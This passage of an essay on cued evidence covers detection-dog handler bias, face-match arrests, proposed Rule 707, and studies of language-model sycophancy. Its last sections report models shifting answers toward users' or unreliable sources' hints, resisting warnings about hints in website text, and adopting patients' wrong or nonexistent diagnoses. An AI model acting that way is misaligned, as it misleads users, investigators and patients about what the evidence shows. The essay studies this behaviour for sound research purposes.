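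Developers might also overcorrect and produce a system that disagrees by default. The post treats this defect as equally serious, and it would have harmed Dela Torre if her lawyer had been wrong. Such a system's answers are still cued, because they depend on what the user wants. A test that measured only agreement would miss this, so the evaluator should include some users who hope the letter is right and others who hope it is wrong, and count shifts in either direction. Withholding the user's hope protects against both defects, since a system that has not been told what she wants cannot agree or disagree with her for that reason.

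## The view that a cued answer may start an inquiry but not prove a fact

Withholding the expected answer from an assistant works only if someone arranges it beforehand and can later prove it. Otherwise, a court can still limit how the answer is used. On this view, police may use an answer that could have been cued to decide where to look, but a court should not count it as proof, or should do so only when independent evidence supports it.

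This view is attractive because nobody has to establish whether a cue influenced the answer. The inquiry should turn up better evidence if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. This argument fails if the first answer shapes the evidence that comes later.

### Keith Pikett's bloodhounds

Keith Pikett, a deputy sheriff in Fort Bend County, Texas, ran scent line-ups with bloodhounds. He advised on hundreds of cases from 1993, according to CultureMap Houston's *A dog's unknowing nose*. Hervey describes his method in *Richard Lynn Winfrey v. The State of Texas*. Pikett set out paint cans about ten paces apart, across the wind so that scent would not blow from one to the next. The cans held scent samples from six white men, one of them the suspect. The dogs smelled a sample from the victim's clothing, walked along the row and alerted if they recognised a match.

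The victim was Murray Burr, a school janitor who was stabbed 28 times at his home in August 2004. Three years later, three of Pikett's dogs alerted at can four, which held Richard Winfrey's scent. Pikett did not know which can was Winfrey's, though Hervey does not say whether anyone else present knew. Three dogs choosing independently and at random would all pick the suspect's can about once in 216 line-ups. But the dogs smelled the same samples and worked with the same handler, so a contaminated sample, or a signal from someone who knew the order, could have misled all three.

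Even a correct match would have proved little. Pikett agreed in court that people can pass on scent by shaking hands, and that a match shows only some relationship between a person and an object. DNA from the scene excluded Winfrey. The bloody fingerprint and shoe print did not match him, and neither did any of 73 hairs. The prosecution also relied on Winfrey's remark that he was the "number one suspect" and on a cellmate's testimony that Winfrey had repeated things he had heard about the murder. The jury convicted him, and he received a 75-year sentence.

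In September 2010 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, acquitted Richard Winfrey. It held that a scent line-up cannot support a conviction alone or as the primary evidence, and that its role is "merely supportive". The judges did not ban line-ups. In a concurring opinion in *Richard Lynn Winfrey v. The State of Texas*, Cochran (2010) points out that Winfrey's lawyer had not objected to the evidence at trial, so the court never had to decide whether the jury should have heard it.

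The ruling left open how much support is enough. Prosecutors argued that they had enough against Winfrey's daughter Megan, whom a jury had also convicted of the murder. In 2013 the court acquitted her too. The majority wrote that the remaining evidence "merely raises a suspicion", according to Police1 (2013), while Presiding Judge Sharon Keller thought the circumstantial evidence was sufficient together. If the other evidence must be nearly sufficient on its own, the line-up can affect the outcome only in close cases.

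### Whether jurors overrate dogs

A judge could instead let jurors hear about the line-up and trust them to discount it. But in *Does the Cold Nose Know?* (1990), the American law professor Andrew Taslitz argued that jurors come to court believing the myth that a dog's nose is infallible, and so give scent evidence more weight than the science supports. He also criticised courts for treating all scent work alike. A drug dog has to decide whether a particular smell is present, while a line-up dog has to pick one person's smell from several similar ones. The Texas judges quoted him on this second point.

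Overrating a scent match can matter more than the weakness of the match as evidence. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 50%, and the match has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, the figure for the cued team in the earlier example. The match should raise the probability to about 71%, but jurors who treated the ratio as 50 would raise it to 98%.

Winfrey's trial fits Taslitz's account. The prosecutor told the jury that he could not explain the mechanics of what the dogs did, "but they sure do it". During deliberations the jurors asked the judge whether it was illegal to convict on the scent evidence alone, which suggests that some were considering it. But one jury's question is weak evidence about jurors in general. A proper test would give mock jurors the same case with and without the dog evidence, and compare its effect on their verdicts with the dog's measured accuracy.

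### Alerts to a body that nobody has found

Alerts from cadaver dogs, which search for the smell of human remains, work well as leads because police can dig where a dog alerts. If they find no body, prosecutors may still offer the alert as evidence that a body was once there. Digging cannot test that claim, because the dog could have smelled odour that remained after the body was gone.

In 2007 a Wisconsin judge excluded such alerts from the trial of Eugene Zapata, whose wife had disappeared in 1976. The judge thought the dogs were no more reliable than a coin toss. The jury could not reach a verdict, and in 2008 Zapata admitted that he had killed her. The ruling had kept the jury from hearing evidence that pointed towards a guilty man, although his admission does not show that every alert was correct.

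The Michigan Court of Appeals took a middle course in *People v. Lane* (2014), in which a father was convicted of murdering his two-year-old daughter, whose body police never found. It allowed the jury to hear about a cadaver dog's alerts, provided that the handler was qualified, the dog was trained and accurate, the scent was not too old or contaminated, and other circumstantial evidence supported the alerts. The court did not require that the handler be unaware of whom the police suspected, which a handler sent to search a missing child's home and her father's car can usually guess.

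### A face match as a lead

A facial recognition program compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces, even if the person in the photograph is not in the database. Police forces that use such programs often have a rule that a match is only a lead. Under the New York Police Department's policy, for instance, a possible match does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest.

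In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through a facial recognition program, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was not the thief. Their report to Detroit detectives described the result as an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest, so the detectives looked for supporting evidence. They put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

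The detectives had technically followed the rule, because they had a second piece of evidence. But the program had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then picked him for the same reason. To use invented figures, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect in 60% of line-ups and an innocent one, whom police suspected for unrelated reasons, in 10%. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If a program has found an innocent person who looks like the thief, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Treating the match and the pick as separate grounds is another case of double counting.

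Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime. A court can check whether police followed these rules from the order of events in the file. It is harder to check whether a detective stopped looking for other suspects because of the match, or read an ambiguous statement in light of it. An AI case summary that names a likely burglar could influence an investigation in the same ways, even if a jury never sees it.

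### Proposed Rule 707

American courts have no settled rule about when an AI system's output can be used as evidence at trial rather than only as a lead. According to a law professor's abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no federal or state rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. If an expert relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires proof that the method is reliable. But the rule may not apply to an officer who merely typed in a question, because that officer is not an expert.

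The party offering the output may then have to satisfy only the rules on authenticity, which set a lower standard. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of *United States v. Gafford*. A woman who suspected that her mail was going missing put an Apple tracking tag in an envelope addressed to herself and followed it to the defendant's home. The court accepted her evidence because she had tried the tag once before and it had worked, although she could not explain how.

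In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to fill the gap. It covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A judge could admit this evidence only if it would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, and came from reliable methods reliably applied, as Rule 702 requires. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

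Of the 59 written comments on the proposal, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" could cover emails and spreadsheets. The committee's reporter answered repeatedly that the rule applied only to output equivalent to an expert's opinion. The Department of Justice called the rule premature, since its supporters could cite only a handful of cases. The American Civil Liberties Union replied in effect that the problem already exists, because prosecutors often introduce the output of investigative tools through officers who do not know how the tools work. It wanted the rule to always require an expert. Others feared that a rule about evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop using experts.

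The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new text, given in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

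The committee did not publish the revised draft for comment and planned instead to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, submitted by LCJ, which represents companies and defence lawyers, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft that no court has to apply.

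### Whether the rule would catch a leading question

The draft's explanatory note lists several ways AI evidence can be unreliable, including biased data, errors of analysis and using a program for a purpose its makers did not intend. It does not mention that a user can influence the answer. A prosecutor could therefore present a study showing that a chatbot makes few errors on neutrally worded questions, and the judge might never ask what the detective typed.

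A careful judge could still use the draft to identify the problem. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case's. A study of neutral questions does not meet that description if the detective wrote that he hoped to charge Reed, the suspect in the earlier example. Judges should also ask what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. The defence could run a paired-prompt test if it had the exact prompt and the same version of the model. The draft does not require such a test, so the defence lawyer would have to know to ask for one.

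*Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules discusses, shows why the prompt matters. An expert had checked his calculation of damages with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed. The judge tried Copilot and got a different figure each time from the same prompt, then found the expert's calculations untrustworthy. In a 2025 case, *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an engineer finished his report on a splitting maul and then used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge saw little risk in this because the conclusions rested on the engineer's own analysis and decades of experience. That is a good reason to admit his opinion, but ChatGPT's agreement should not give the opinion extra weight, particularly if he had told ChatGPT what he thought.

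The rule would also come too late to help many people, because the revised draft concerns evidence at trial, and the federal rules of evidence do not generally apply when a judge issues an arrest or search warrant. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false face match. The committee's reporter describes this as the kind of problem that Rule 707 addresses. The rule could have kept the match from a jury, but it would not have prevented the arrest.

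### The harm a lead can do

Much can depend on whether a cued answer may start an inquiry. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed police to use sniffer dogs with less cause than other searches require, because it considered the dogs accurate and the intrusion small. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, disputes both points in research described in The Canadian Press' *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026). She argues that handlers can cue a dog by slowing down beside a suspect, and that Canada has no national standards for training, testing or deploying police dogs. A dog search can also humiliate and frighten people. Gordon finds the same unearned trust in ballistics and bloodstain analysis, where most examiners are police officers who may know the investigators' theory before they begin.

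Gordon cites the New South Wales review as showing that dogs alerted falsely 74% of the time, but these alerts were only unconfirmed, and some may have been correct. She also writes that successful alerts are "often no better than chance". Whether a find rate of 26% beats chance depends on how many people in the crowd carried drugs. If 5% did, police were about five times as likely to find drugs after an alert as in a random search. Her objection to the intrusion still holds, since police found no drugs on nearly three-quarters of the people the dogs picked out.

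A rule about proof will seldom help those people, because police who find nothing usually have nothing to prosecute. Other people are harmed before a trial can correct the mistake. Texas Tribune (2011) reports that two men sued the City of Houston after police wrongly charged them with a triple murder because Pikett's dogs had identified them. The dogs also picked out Calvin Miller in a rape and robbery case, and DNA evidence later cleared him. According to Texas Tribune (2013), Megan Winfrey had been imprisoned since 2007 when the Texas court acquitted her.

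The opposite objection is that excluding cued answers from trials discards useful evidence. If the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 90%, a match with a likelihood ratio of only 2.4 should raise it to about 96%, and in a close case that could properly decide the verdict. Investigators could still use programs that search public records for missing children, so one commenter's fear that Rule 707 would exclude the programs' output seems misplaced. Exclusion does the most harm when investigators cannot use the lead to find better evidence, as in Zapata's case, where the alleged crime was 30 years old and there was no body to find. A court that admits the evidence in such a case needs a measurement of how often the assistant is right when its handler expects a particular answer.

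When police use an answer as a lead, they could match the intrusiveness of their next step to the strength of the answer. A face match might justify checking public records or asking a suspect where he was, but not arresting him. Detectives arrested Robert Williams for the Shinola theft without first asking whether he had an alibi. At about the time of the theft, he was driving home from work and had posted a video of himself in the car.

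## Whether handlers' expectations change what detection dogs report

How much these safeguards matter depends on how strongly a handler's expectation affects the answer. The invented team in the earlier examples falsely alerted on 10% of blanks without a cue and 40% with one. Two experiments on real teams come closest to providing real figures. In the first, from 2011, researchers misled handlers about where targets were. In the second, from 2020, researchers told some handlers how many targets there were and left the rest to guess.

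### False alerts in a church

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested 18 dog-and-handler teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. The teams came from police agencies and all held certificates, according to UC Davis Health (2011), part of the researchers' university. The researchers chose a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives. Each team searched four rooms there twice, for five minutes at a time, in an order that varied between teams.

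None of the four rooms contained a target, but the researchers told the handlers that each might contain up to three, and that red paper would mark a target's position in two of the rooms. One room had only the paper, one had only decoys (hidden sausages and tennis balls to attract the dogs), one had paper marking the place where a decoy was hidden, and one had neither. An observer recorded where each handler reported an alert.

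The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article critical of drug dogs, counts 21 searches without an alert out of 144, so teams reported at least one false alert in 85% of searches. According to *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011), the most detailed critique of the experiment, one team apparently reported no alerts. That team accounts for eight of the 21 searches without an alert, and the other 17 teams had 13 in 136.

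The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but their locations did. When paper was present, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else, including at the unmarked sausages and tennis balls. Lit and colleagues conclude that human suggestion outweighed the dogs' own interest. The paper had meaning only for the handlers. If the false alerts had come mainly from dogs lingering at a tempting smell, they should have clustered at the decoys, with or without paper.

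The comparison was somewhat uneven. The handlers were told explicitly that a target was at the paper, while the dogs were tempted with hidden food and toys that their training had probably taught them to ignore. A stronger temptation might have drawn more alerts.

### How much of this was due to expectation

The figure of 85% does not measure the effect of expectation, because the study included no searches in which the handlers expected to find nothing. Even in the room without paper or decoys, they believed that there might be three targets.

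The paper can have made only a modest difference to whether a team alerted at all. Clean searches were more common in the rooms without it, but there were only 21 in total, and the team that never alerted accounts for four in the marked rooms. So at most 17 of the 72 searches without paper were clean. This means that at least 76% of searches without the paper had a false alert, compared with at most 94% of searches with it, a difference of no more than 18 percentage points. A much larger difference was unlikely because the handlers already expected targets in every room.

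The experiment also cannot show whether a dog responded to its handler or the handler misread the dog. Nobody filmed the searches, so this could not be checked afterwards. UC Davis Health quotes Lit as saying that researchers should repeat the experiment with video.

The experiment had no targets, so it measured only false alerts, and we can't calculate a hit rate or likelihood ratio from it. It does set an upper limit on the likelihood ratio for these teams under these instructions. Even if they had alerted in every room with a target, an alert somewhere in a room would have been only about 1.2 times as probable with a target as without one (100% divided by 85%).

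### What police-dog trainers objected to

Many trainers and handlers denounced the study. In a 2017 NPR report, Lit called it "a real career-ender" because she could not get handlers to cooperate with further research. Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt the researchers had duped the handlers.

Ensminger and Papet object more specifically that the rooms may not have been free of target odour. To convince handlers that they were hiding targets, the researchers carried sealed bags of marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and put them down briefly by the door. The gunpowder weighed about 170 grams, whereas many trainers use one to ten grams. The researchers reported that no dog alerted near those doors, but they ran no searches in rooms where the bags had never been. Ensminger and Papet also mention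 art supplies and a first-aid kit whose chemicals might have interested the dogs.

Contamination could help explain why there were so many false alerts, but not why they clustered at the paper, unless the paper had also picked up the odour. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the number of false alerts than on the finding about where they occurred.

They also object that the study was unrealistic. A handler who believes that red paper marks a target is like an officer who knows that someone has just left a pound of marijuana in a car, whereas at most traffic stops the officer has only a suspicion. This does limit how far the result applies, but some handlers are very confident in practice. Gunnar Fulmer, a police dog handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that the dogs mainly confirm what officers already suspect, and that they alert about 99% of the time.

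A test that Roger Abrantes published in 2012 contradicts the church experiment less than it seems to. According to K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), the dogs found the targets whatever their handlers believed. Handlers' beliefs did seem to increase false alerts, but the increase was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The invented team also finds nearly as many targets without a cue as with one, and its extra false alerts cause the damage. A small test can easily miss an increase in false alerts.

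The same blog describes a class in which the instructor told a handler that the scent was in the third box on the left. The handler lost her bearings during the search and expected her dog to find it on the other side. The dog turned its head sharply at the correct box, sniffed it intensely and pushed it across the floor, and the instructor had to tell her to reward it. Her mistake had not misled the dog, but she would probably have missed the find without the instructor.

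Other trainers have accepted the problem and changed their methods. The trainer in the IAABC Foundation Journal teaches handlers to keep walking at the same pace past every object, so that stopping cannot become a signal to the dog. Fred Helfers, who designed a double-blind test for a police-dog association in the Pacific Northwest, rolls dice to decide where the drugs go, so several searches in a row are sometimes empty. WSIU reports that he recalled new teams failing a series of empty searches at another event because the handlers could not accept that there was nothing to find. Handlers in a blind test don't know where the drugs are, but they may still expect to find some because most tests contain them.

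### Telling handlers how many targets there are

DeChant and colleagues tested a less specific expectation. They told only about half the handlers that the three areas held two targets and that one area was blank. Of the 59 teams, 20 were professional, searching for anything from explosives to bed bugs, and 39 took part in scent-detection sports. If expecting a target causes false alerts, the uninformed handlers should have reported more of them in the blank area, but informed and uninformed handlers did not differ significantly in either the professional or the sport teams.

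False alerts were still common. In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams reported at least one. The professional teams found the target in 50% of searches of the first area and 65% of the second. Even if every false alert in those two areas came from a team that missed the target, an alert somewhere in an area was only about 1.8 times as likely when the area contained a target. This figure is rough because it comes from 20 teams, but it suggests that much of the 85% in the church might have occurred without the paper or the talk of three targets in every room.

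The lack of a difference between the groups is weak evidence that expectation does no harm, because the instructions may not have changed what the handlers expected. In a questionnaire after the searches, both groups gave similar answers about whether they had expected a target in the blank area, and chance could easily explain the small difference (p = 0.82). But the handlers may have misremembered, or been reluctant to admit that the information had influenced them. The uninformed sport handlers also searched for longer, which suggests that the instructions had some effect.

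Missed targets made the informed group's expectations less clear. Only eight of its 20 sport handlers had found both targets before they reached the blank area, so the other 12 had reason to think a target was still to come. The eight could work out that the area was empty, but two of them still reported a false alert there, so a handler's belief about the number of targets can't be the only cause of false alerts. DeChant and colleagues found that the sport teams' false alerts in the first two areas came about 20 seconds later than their correct ones. They suggest that a dog that has found nothing may alert in the hope of a reward.

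The groups were also small, with ten professional teams in each. If six teams in one group and two in the other had given false alerts, the difference would not have been statistically significant on a standard test. For the sport teams, the margin of error on the difference was about 31 percentage points either way, so a real effect as large as the invented team's 30 points could have gone undetected.

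In a second experiment, 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams searched once under single-blind and once under double-blind conditions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. But the "double-blind" search would not have satisfied Pfungst, because the researcher who knew where the target was stayed in the room, facing the wall. She was also trained and knew about unintentional cueing, so her behaviour in the single-blind search may not represent that of an ordinary assessor. Every search contained a target, so the comparison did not cover false alerts in empty rooms.

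The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that what handlers were told changed the average number of false alerts, but the church experiment found that it affected where those alerts occurred. That finding is most worrying for a scent line-up where the handler knows the suspect's position. It also matters when police run a dog past a row of cars and suspect one of them. At an ordinary traffic stop there is only one car, so the main question is whether suspicion makes an alert more likely, which neither experiment answers well.

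### Evidence that handlers steer dogs

Video and field reports give some direct evidence that handlers signal to their dogs. Ensminger and Papet describe a 2010 study in which dogs smelled fragments of a car bomb and then followed a person's trail. Two dogs picked out decoys, and the researchers concluded from the videos that the handlers had cued the dogs, even though the handlers knew they were on camera.

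In *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* (2026), researchers trained a dog to find the winter shelters of adders. At one of two sites where radio tracking had confirmed a snake, the dog alerted correctly in a search meant to be double-blind. But the handler knew the area from earlier surveys and had unintentionally directed the dog there, so the researchers did not count the alert as independent. At the other site, the dog found the snake when neither the handler nor the assistants had any prior information. Handlers can evidently steer dogs, but two incidents with particular teams do not show how often this happens.

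Double-blind testing can also show that a team lacks a skill. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (2026) tested dogs that follow one person's scent. The dogs often followed a trail for a long way but chose between different people's trails no better than chance. The study did not test handlers who knew the right trail, so it cannot show whether knowing it would have improved the results.

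### How courts have used the church experiment

Courts had heard arguments about cueing before 2011 and usually rejected them. In a 2010 Iowa case, the handler walked backwards in front of his dog, tapping the vehicle and saying "Drugs!" The court reasoned that he could not have cued the dog to the place where police later found drugs unless he already knew the drugs were there. Ensminger and Papet call this illogical. The church experiment supports them, because its handlers reported alerts where they wrongly believed there were drugs or explosives. A handler who happens to suspect the right place can cue a dog to it in the same way.

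Ensminger and Papet nevertheless thought courts should use the study to decide how much weight to give an alert, not to exclude dog evidence altogether. That seems right, because the experiment shows that handlers' beliefs can affect reported alerts, but not whether they affected the alert at a particular car.

In 2013 a federal judge in Wisconsin gave the study little weight. In that case, another officer had told the handler about his own past experience with the suspect and remarked that it was a good night to be working. The judge agreed with the government that nearly every request for a dog creates some expectation, because police have a reason for asking. But if handlers normally have some expectation, courts especially need to know how often teams alert falsely under those conditions.

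Waddoups, in *United States v. Esteban* (2017), took the problem more seriously. A Utah trooper had stopped Jerry Esteban's pickup and messaged a dog handler, Trooper Kade Loveland, that "just from the window" he had some suspicions. Loveland arrived and led his dog, Drago, round the truck for about two minutes. Drago froze and stared at the tailgate, but he did not sit as he had been trained to do. The troopers searched the tailgate and found about two pounds of methamphetamine.

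Lawrence Myers, a veterinarian who had studied dogs at Auburn University for 33 years, cited the church experiment while explaining why certification should use double-blind tests. Sergeant Wendell Nope, who ran Utah's certification programme, replied that an assessor has to know where the drugs are to grade a dog's work, and that his programme taught assessors not to give cues. The programme had tried having assessors watch by video, but he found this tedious and too slow. Waddoups called Nope's confidence that people can learn to avoid cueing "overly optimistic", since most cues are unintentional. He ruled that Drago's behaviour did not provide probable cause, and excluded the drugs from evidence. He had also found the stop invalid and unlawfully prolonged, so the exclusion did not depend on his finding about Drago.

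The opinion's account of Myers's testimony wrongly describes the dogs in the church as giving a final trained response. The researchers recorded only what handlers reported. The error makes the experiment look like proof that handlers cue dogs, and leaves out the possibility that handlers thought they saw alerts that never happened. The distinction mattered for Drago because Loveland conceded that, to an extent, only he could tell when the dog was indicating drugs without giving the full response.

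### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would vary separately whether a target is present and whether the handler expects one. Researchers would place targets in a randomly chosen half of a set of cars that had never held drugs, and nobody at the site would know which half. Before each search, the handler would randomly receive either a neutral message or one like the message to Loveland. The handler would then write down how likely a target seemed, so the researchers would not have to rely on the handler's memory.

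The researchers would also need to record the dog's behaviour separately from the handler's report. *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* (2023) shows how to do this. Two experimenters reviewed video of each search and noted whether the dog gave its trained response and what the handler called. If the handler never led the dog to the sample, the experimenters counted this as the handler's error, not the dog's miss. In the new experiment, the reviewers should see only the dog and should not know which message the handler received. If a suspicious message increased false reports but not false trained responses, the handlers would be misreading their dogs. If it increased both, the handlers' behaviour would be affecting the dogs.

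Some searches should also keep the dog from seeing its handler's reactions. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026), a test of explosives dogs, the handlers turned their backs while the dogs searched. An operator watched by video and switched on a light to show whether an alert was correct. If suspicious messages increased the dogs' own false responses only when the handlers faced them, visible signals from the handlers would be the likely cause. Replacing the handler with a stranger would be a poorer control because, as one handler told Sucher and colleagues, a dog doesn't work the same way for everyone.

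The number of searches an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. If each search used a different team, the experiment would need about 32 blank searches with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alerts from 10% to 40%, and about 173 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%. Testing every team with both messages would reduce these numbers. To measure the effect on the hit rate, the experiment would also need a similar set of searches with targets.

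Handlers would have to agree beforehand that some messages might mislead them. Knowing this could make them more cautious than they are on patrol and so hide part of the effect. Without their agreement, though, researchers could lose handlers' cooperation, as Lit did. Certifying bodies could collect the data more easily than researchers because they already test teams regularly. With the teams' consent, they could give handlers a randomly chosen message before each search and keep the results in the same file as the score.

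## Whether language models shift towards the answer a user expects

Researchers can measure the effect of an expectation more precisely in a language model than in a dog team, because they can ask the model the same question hundreds of times with and without a hint. Research on sycophancy in language models goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues reported that models repeat users' stated views. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Newer experiments measure how far a hint shifts the model's answer.

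### A hint from a professor, a friend or a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, on four-option exam questions from many academic subjects. The researchers chose 800 questions for each model and picked one option in each question as the target, whether or not it was correct. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with a sentence suggesting the target, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". Other versions attributed the hint to a professor or a friend. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Qwen and Gemma answered each version of a question 500 times and SmolLM3 200 times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the probability of each option.

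They measured the effect in log-odds. The log-odds of an answer with probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. If the model chooses the target with probability p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it, the shift is

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Suppose a model gives an answer 30% of the time, which is odds of about 0.43. A shift of 1.0 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.72, to about 1.17, so the model now gives that answer 54% of the time. The same shift would raise an answer from 90% to only 96%. Log-odds therefore let us compare shifts in answers the model gave only some of the time with shifts in answers it already gave most of the time.

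The dog's opinion produced an average shift of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. Shifts of that size would raise a 30% answer to about 82% in Qwen and 77% in Gemma. The friend's opinion had almost the same effect, and the professor's had a larger one, 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. One of Qwen's written explanations included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

The average shift was roughly constant for answers that the model had chosen between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint. The shift varied a lot between questions, but answers that moved a long way after the dog's hint usually also moved a long way after the friend's, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the shift as the sum of two numbers, one for the source of the hint and one for how easily the answer moves.

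A shift in log-odds can be converted into the likelihood ratios used earlier for dogs. Suppose that, without a cue, a model answers "yes" 90% of the time when "yes" is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 9, like an alert from the invented dog team. A shift of 1.0 towards "yes" raises those rates to 96% and 23%, and the ratio falls to about 4.1. With Qwen's average shift for the dog, the rates become 99% and 55%, and the ratio is only 1.8. This calculation assumes that the result for exam questions carries over to yes-or-no questions, but it shows how a model could keep finding nearly every true case while its "yes" became much weaker evidence.

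### Hints from sources declared unreliable

A professor's opinion is some evidence about an exam question, so a model ought to move towards it. To work out how far, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma about a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. This predictor names a given option with probability r if that option is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3r/(1 − r), and its logarithm is the shift in the option's log-odds that Bayes' rule requires.

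A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so the shift should be zero. Below 25% the named answer should become less likely, and a predictor that is always wrong rules it out. The average shifts, on 200 questions for each model, were very different:

| Declared accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | answer ruled out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
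| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

When the predictor was declared to be always wrong, Qwen still chose the predictor's answer 79% of the time, up from 49% without a hint. When the declared accuracy was 95%, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, so a test that used only reliable sources would have made Qwen look well calibrated.

Both models shifted away from an answer when the prompt rejected it directly. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But when an unreliable source endorsed an answer, the models neither ignored the endorsement nor counted it against the answer.

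Explicit warnings helped only partly. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced a shift of about 0.44 in the wrong direction, enough to move a 30% answer to 40%. In another test, the researchers put the hint in a passage presented as website text and warned the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shift by one to two units but left it well above zero. If a police force used models like these, telling them to disregard the detective's theory would be a weaker safeguard than deleting the theory from the request.

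### How reward training could produce the shift

Guo and colleagues also suggest how training might cause this. Suppose developers give a model a reward R whenever it chooses the hinted answer, and a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from how it behaved before this training. The behaviour that maximises the reward minus the penalty raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, for example, the increase is about 1.67, however unreliable the source of the hint.

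That calculation compares the model before and after training, on a question with a hint. The experiment compared answers with and without a hint, all after training. Guo and colleagues connect the two by splitting the final shift into three parts:

Δ = A + B − C.

A is the shift that the hint caused before reward training. B is the amount training added to the hinted answer's log-odds when the hint was present. C is the amount training added to the same answer's log-odds when there was no hint. C need not be zero, because the model uses the same internal numbers for both kinds of question, so training on one kind can change its answers to the other.

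They could not measure these parts in Qwen or Gemma because they had no copies of the models from before the training. Instead they built a very small model and taught it an artificial task with two sources of hints. One source picked the right one of four answers about 47.5% of the time, and the other gave no information. The small model first learned to give each source its proper weight. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either one. It began to shift substantially towards the useless source's answers, though it still followed the better source more. The three language models showed the same pattern, responding clearly to the dog and more strongly to the professor.

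This shows that reward training could produce the effect, but not that it did. The researchers rewarded hint-following directly, whereas developers reward answers that people prefer, and agreement is only one reason for preferring an answer. They also chose to analyse the small model at the stage of training when its results looked most like the language models' results. The language models were also small, with two to four billion adjustable numbers, because hundreds of runs per question on a large model would have cost too much. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models follow the same pattern.

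### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Some medical experiments have used larger models and more realistic pressure. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases adapted from medical exams and published case reports. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without mentioning new symptoms.

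By the end, the models had adopted the patient's diagnosis as the most likely one in 23.2% of conversations, rising to 32.1% when the patient proposed a condition close to the correct one. Some models also accepted diseases that do not exist. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of the conversations where the patient proposed one, compared with 26.2% for a version with extra medical training.

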